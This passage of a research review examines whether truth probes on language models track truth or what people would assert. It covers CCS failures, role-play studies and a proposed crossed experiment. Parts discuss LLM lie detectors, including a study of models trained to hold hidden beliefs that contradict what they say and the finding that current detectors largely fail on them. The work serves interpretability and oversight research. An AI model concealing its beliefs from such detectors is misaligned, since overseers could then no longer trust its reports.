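Harding's condition is that a representation must be able to get a property wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) explains that representing something correctly should then explain a system's successes, and misrepresenting it should explain its failures. The paper rejects this requirement, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success at a particular task. In text prediction, for example, a model that rates the dyslexia myth as true will often correctly predict what people write about dyslexia. Evidence about a feature's function has to come from what later layers do with it and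 from what training rewarded.

### Probes that find a character's opinion

Some probes use no truth labels, which might seem to avoid the problem of human answer keys. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), introduced by Burns and colleagues, takes each question in two versions, one ending in "yes" (x⁺) and one in "no" (x⁻). It then looks for a probe p whose outputs for the two versions behave like the probabilities of a statement and its denial. The loss for each question is

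[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy this loss perfectly. Let h be 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, in any pattern, and set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term becomes (h − h)², which is zero. The second term is also zero because one of the two probabilities is always zero. A probe that tracks whether Alice thinks a statement is true can therefore reach the same loss as one that tracks whether it is true.

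The proof shows only that such probes could exist, so Farquhar and colleagues tested which ones training finds. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether movie reviews were positive. One version of the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and included her opinion of each review, which was randomly assigned. CCS and two other methods that train without labels classified the reviews well when the prompt didn't mention Alice, but when it did, they predicted her opinion accurately and failed to classify the reviews.

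Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, not a representation of Alice's opinion. The words match when, for example, "Alice thinks it is positive" is followed by "I think it is positive".

That explanation fits their next test less well. In it, Alice identified the topic of short texts and always gave a wrong answer when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt didn't include her opinion on the final text. Almost half of the probes from 50 CCS runs with different random starting points gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, but they were still right about other topics. The two other unlabeled methods mostly gave the right answer for companies too.

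A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the hidden states contained the right answers. Correct labels can therefore stop a probe from learning Alice's opinion. To stop it from learning popular opinion, the labeled examples must include cases where popular opinion is wrong.

### How surrounding text moves the score

Irrelevant sentences near a statement can change its probe score, even though they don't affect whether it is true. Schouten and colleagues placed premises before a statement and measured how much its score changed. In one example, they put the premise that New York is in the northern hemisphere before an answer about which month has the shortest days there. They fitted some probes on statements without premises and others on statements with them.

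For Llama 2 7B, a probe fitted without premises gave the statements an average probability of 0.50 on their own. Supporting premises raised this to 0.78 and contradicting premises lowered it to 0.24, as they should. But unrelated premises moved individual scores about 0.9 times as much as relevant ones did, and strings of random characters moved them slightly more than relevant premises did. For a probe fitted with premises, both effects fell to between 0.5 and 0.6 times the effect of a relevant premise. A comparison of training stages should therefore use the same surrounding text throughout and measure how much irrelevant text moves the score at each stage.

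Schouten and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B. In the later layers, the tuned model's scores depended more than the base model's on whether the text had labelled a premise correct or incorrect. They suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they contradict its own assessment. An assertability feature would shift this way, but a truth feature might too if the model had learned to accept premises for the sake of argument.

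They found better evidence that Llama 2 13B uses the probe's direction. Moving a premise toward "false" along that direction lowered the probe scores of statements that followed from it, by up to about ten percentage points, and raised the scores of statements it contradicted. The direction therefore seems to play some part in inference. However, the experiment measured the effect with probe scores, so it doesn't show how much the model's answers would have changed.

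### True statements that break expectations

Ying and colleagues separated truth from what a user expects by putting ordinary statements after the request "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". A user who makes this request expects falsehoods, so the researchers labeled the true statements as lies and the false ones as honest.

A probe trained on these reversed labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truths and falsehoods. If it had learned only truth, its AUROC would have been 0, with every ordinary truth ranked below every falsehood. If it had learned whether a statement fits the request, it should have scored close to 1, because a user who asks for a fact expects a true one. The result is closer to 0, but it suggests that the probe also picked up something other than truth.

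The opposite test gives more reason to doubt ordinary truth probes. Probes trained on plain statements had an AUROC of roughly 0.55 on the expectation-inverted set. Because the labels were reversed, a perfect truth probe would have scored 0. A score near 0.5 means that the request to be dishonest largely removed the probes' ability to rank truths above falsehoods.

Ying and colleagues reply that a general truth direction can exist despite such failures. They think some truth directions are more general than others, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement picks up a mixture of them. As evidence, they removed the directions that worked for many kinds of statement from the hidden states, and found that others remained that worked for one kind and were near chance on the rest. When they instead erased the information that identified one kind of truth, refitted probes could still separate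 true from false in the other kinds.

One failed transfer does not show that a model has no general truth direction. A model could also have separate features for truth and assertability, in which case researchers would need to find out which one a given probe reads.

Their best evidence for a general direction is a probe trained on all the datasets together, including the expectation-inverted set, which did well on each. To do so, the probe had to score false statements above true ones after the dishonest request, while doing the reverse after ordinary requests. A direction that behaves this way tracks whether a statement fits what the user asked for, which is closer to assertability than to truth.

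### Role-play and the beliefs of past eras

Role-play changes what a model would assert without changing the facts. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and Qwen3 8B play 15 historical characters, ten real people and five general types. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 on matching topics that the character would have rejected. For Charles Darwin, one believed statement was that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Because the statements in both groups are all false, a difference between the groups can't come from truth.

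They induced the characters with prompts, with examples and with two kinds of fine-tuning. The milder kind was SFT on 300 answers given in character. The stronger kind, open character training, used DPO and then trained the model to describe itself as the character. For comparison, they used emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. The probe scores are scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

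| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in the score of the false beliefs | False claims defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on a character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Open character training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

(The first figure for emergent misalignment covers statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, and the second covers a wider set.)

After SFT, the model gave its identity in character 98% of the time, but the probe's scores for the characters' false beliefs hardly moved toward "true". This is fairly strong evidence that the probe doesn't simply track what the model would say in its current role. These falsehoods scored 0.43 on average after SFT, which implies about 0.38 before it, well above the typical falsehood's score of 0. Falsehoods that the characters would have rejected had similar scores, so the high starting point probably reflects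 the type of statement, since claims about old science are harder to judge than claims about which country a city is in.

After open character training, both the frozen and refitted probes detected a rise in the scores of the character's false beliefs relative to the matching falsehoods, but only the refitted probe detected a fall in the scores of modern truths that the character's era rejected. That fall may be real even though the frozen probe missed it, because the trained model also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often.

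Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. The test also cannot distinguish a feature that tracks truth from one that tracks what informed people now accept, because the aether theory is false and informed people today reject it.

### Separating truth from likelihood and compliance

In that study, the model read the statements in the user's message rather than writing them itself. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) used falsehoods that models wrote while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and compared them with the correct answers the same models gave as ordinary assistants.

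At first, the character's prompt came before every falsehood and the assistant's prompt before every truth, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers then put both answers after the character's prompt. They also built three sets in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains wrong answers that a scoring rule rewards, which makes the next wrong answer more probable than the right one.
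- **Persona belief.** The character privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to express it.
- **Compliance.** The user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers are "(13)" and "[11]".

The table shows how well each probe ranks true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B, as AUROC.

| What the probe trained on | Character's prompt for both answers | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
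|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare factual statements | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements as assistant replies | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict given facts | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| The new probe | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The probe trained on bare statements did very well on the likelihood test, which is good evidence that it doesn't just track how probable an answer is. It failed the compliance test almost completely, scoring "[11]" above "(13)". Following an instruction is one way an answer can be acceptable, so this result supports the assertability hypothesis for that probe. All but one of the other existing probes also scored below 0.4 on compliance, and the exception ranked answers in reverse on some of the other tests.

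To train the new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added questions for which the prompt instructs the model to answer incorrectly, and labeled both possible answers by whether they were true. The probe's perfect score on compliance is unsurprising because its training data separated truth from compliance. Its score of 0.98 with the character's prompt is more informative because its training data included no such characters. But a probe that passes the three tests can still fail elsewhere. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three but had an AUROC of only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

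The new probe may still track what an ordinary assistant would say, because the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly when it played no character. For these questions, the true answer was always the assistant's usual answer too.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, and checked those beliefs against the models' written reasoning and their behavior on new tasks. Detectors based on hidden states or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A separate model that read the written reasoning reached 82% balanced accuracy, partly because the study had selected beliefs that were visible there. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

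### Misconceptions as test cases

Misconceptions most closely resemble the 50 decisive statements, because they are false and many people accept them. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted probes on TruthfulQA in 11 models and reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 on held-out questions. The probes detected misconceptions far better than P(True) and semantic entropy did, but only matched them on standard questions. At first sight, this suggests that models represent misconceptions as false while their outputs favor them.

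The lowest figure, 0.80, comes from the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. A model this small seems unlikely to have learned the corrections to most of these myths. More likely, the probes partly read the wording of the dataset's correct answers, an explanation already raised for Armstrong and colleagues' results. Cho and colleagues checked for answer length and simple surface features, but these checks might miss a general debunking tone. Probes trained on a single dataset also transferred poorly, with AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on the others. Training on several datasets together raised the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

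TruthfulQA alone can't show whether a feature tracks truth or what people would say, because most of its items contrast a popular error with its correction. A probe that gave low scores to whatever sounds popular would do well on it but fail on ordinary facts, which are popular and true.

### A crossed design

A better test would cross truth with assertability, using 250 statements of each kind.

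| | People would assert it | People would not assert it |
|---|---|---|
| True | Paris is in France | A day on Mercury lasts longer than its year |
| False | A common sign of dyslexia is seeing letters backwards | Paris is in China |

Experts would supply the truth labels, and a survey would measure how many people accept each statement. The statements in all four groups should have similar lengths, topics and numbers of negations. If the groups are the same size, truth and assertability are unrelated, so a probe that detects only assertability would classify truth with 50% accuracy instead of 95%.

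Researchers could then estimate the effects of truth and assertability from the four groups' average probe scores. Suppose true statements average 0.9 if assertable and 0.6 if not, and false statements average 0.4 if assertable and 0.1 if not. Truth raises the score by 0.5 whether or not a statement is assertable, and assertability raises it by 0.3 for both true and false statements, so this probe tracks both, but truth more strongly. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1, each effect has a standard error of 0.06. With the original 950 agreements and 50 exceptions, the standard error would be 0.15, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the two small groups.

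The procedure would have six steps:

1. Choose a release with a checkpoint after each stage, such as OLMo 3 or Tülu 3, and present every statement to every checkpoint as the same bare text.
2. Check that each checkpoint has the relevant information by asking questions that depend on the fact without stating it. Someone who knows about Mercury's long day can work out that ten of its years contain fewer than ten sunrises.
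3. Fit one probe on the base model using only the two groups where truth and assertability agree, as most existing datasets do. Freeze it and apply it to all four groups at every checkpoint.
4. At each checkpoint, refit one probe on all four groups with truth labels and another with assertability labels.
5. Repeat the measurements with only the audience changed, for example from a parenting forum to a medical journal.
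6. Steer the model along the frozen probe's direction, and measure both whether it will state the sentence and how it answers new questions that depend on the fact.

The frozen probe shows what an ordinary truth probe was detecting, while the refitted probes show whether the model's activations contain information about truth and about assertability.

The steering step needs questions about a sentence's consequences because lowering either the sentence's truth score or its assertability score will make the model less likely to state it. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest lowering the model's rating of "umbrellas help keep people dry", then asking what to take out in the rain and checking whether the model still recommends an umbrella.

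| Measurement | If the feature tracks truth | If the feature tracks assertability |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe on the base model | The myth scores low and the Mercury fact high | The myth scores high and the Mercury fact low |
| Change of audience | No change | Scores follow what the audience accepts |
| Frozen probe after later training | Truth still determines the score | Acceptance still determines it, and preference training shifts it toward what judges approve |
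| Steering the Mercury fact toward "false" | The answer about sunrises changes | The model is less willing to state the fact, and the answer about sunrises mostly stays the same |

Moore's paradox is another way to change assertability while keeping the words and the facts the same. *Assertion and Belief* asked 12 models whether it makes sense for someone to say a sentence of the form "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". When the speaker was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet instead of asserting it, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 with it off. For an ordinary coherent sentence, the increases were 6 and 15 points. If the prompt also specified the weather and the speaker's belief, a truth probe should score the sentence the same in both settings, while an assertability probe should score it higher when the speaker is reading.

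Even the crossed design relies on experts for its truth labels, so it separates truth from popular acceptance but not from expert acceptance. Problems that a program can check would help. For example, if a notebook and a pen cost $1.30 together and the notebook costs $1 more than the pen, the tempting price for the pen is 30 cents, but the correct price is 15 cents. A program can generate thousands of such problems with new numbers and compute the answers, so the truth labels would not depend on what anyone accepts. A survey would still need to confirm that people choose the tempting answer.
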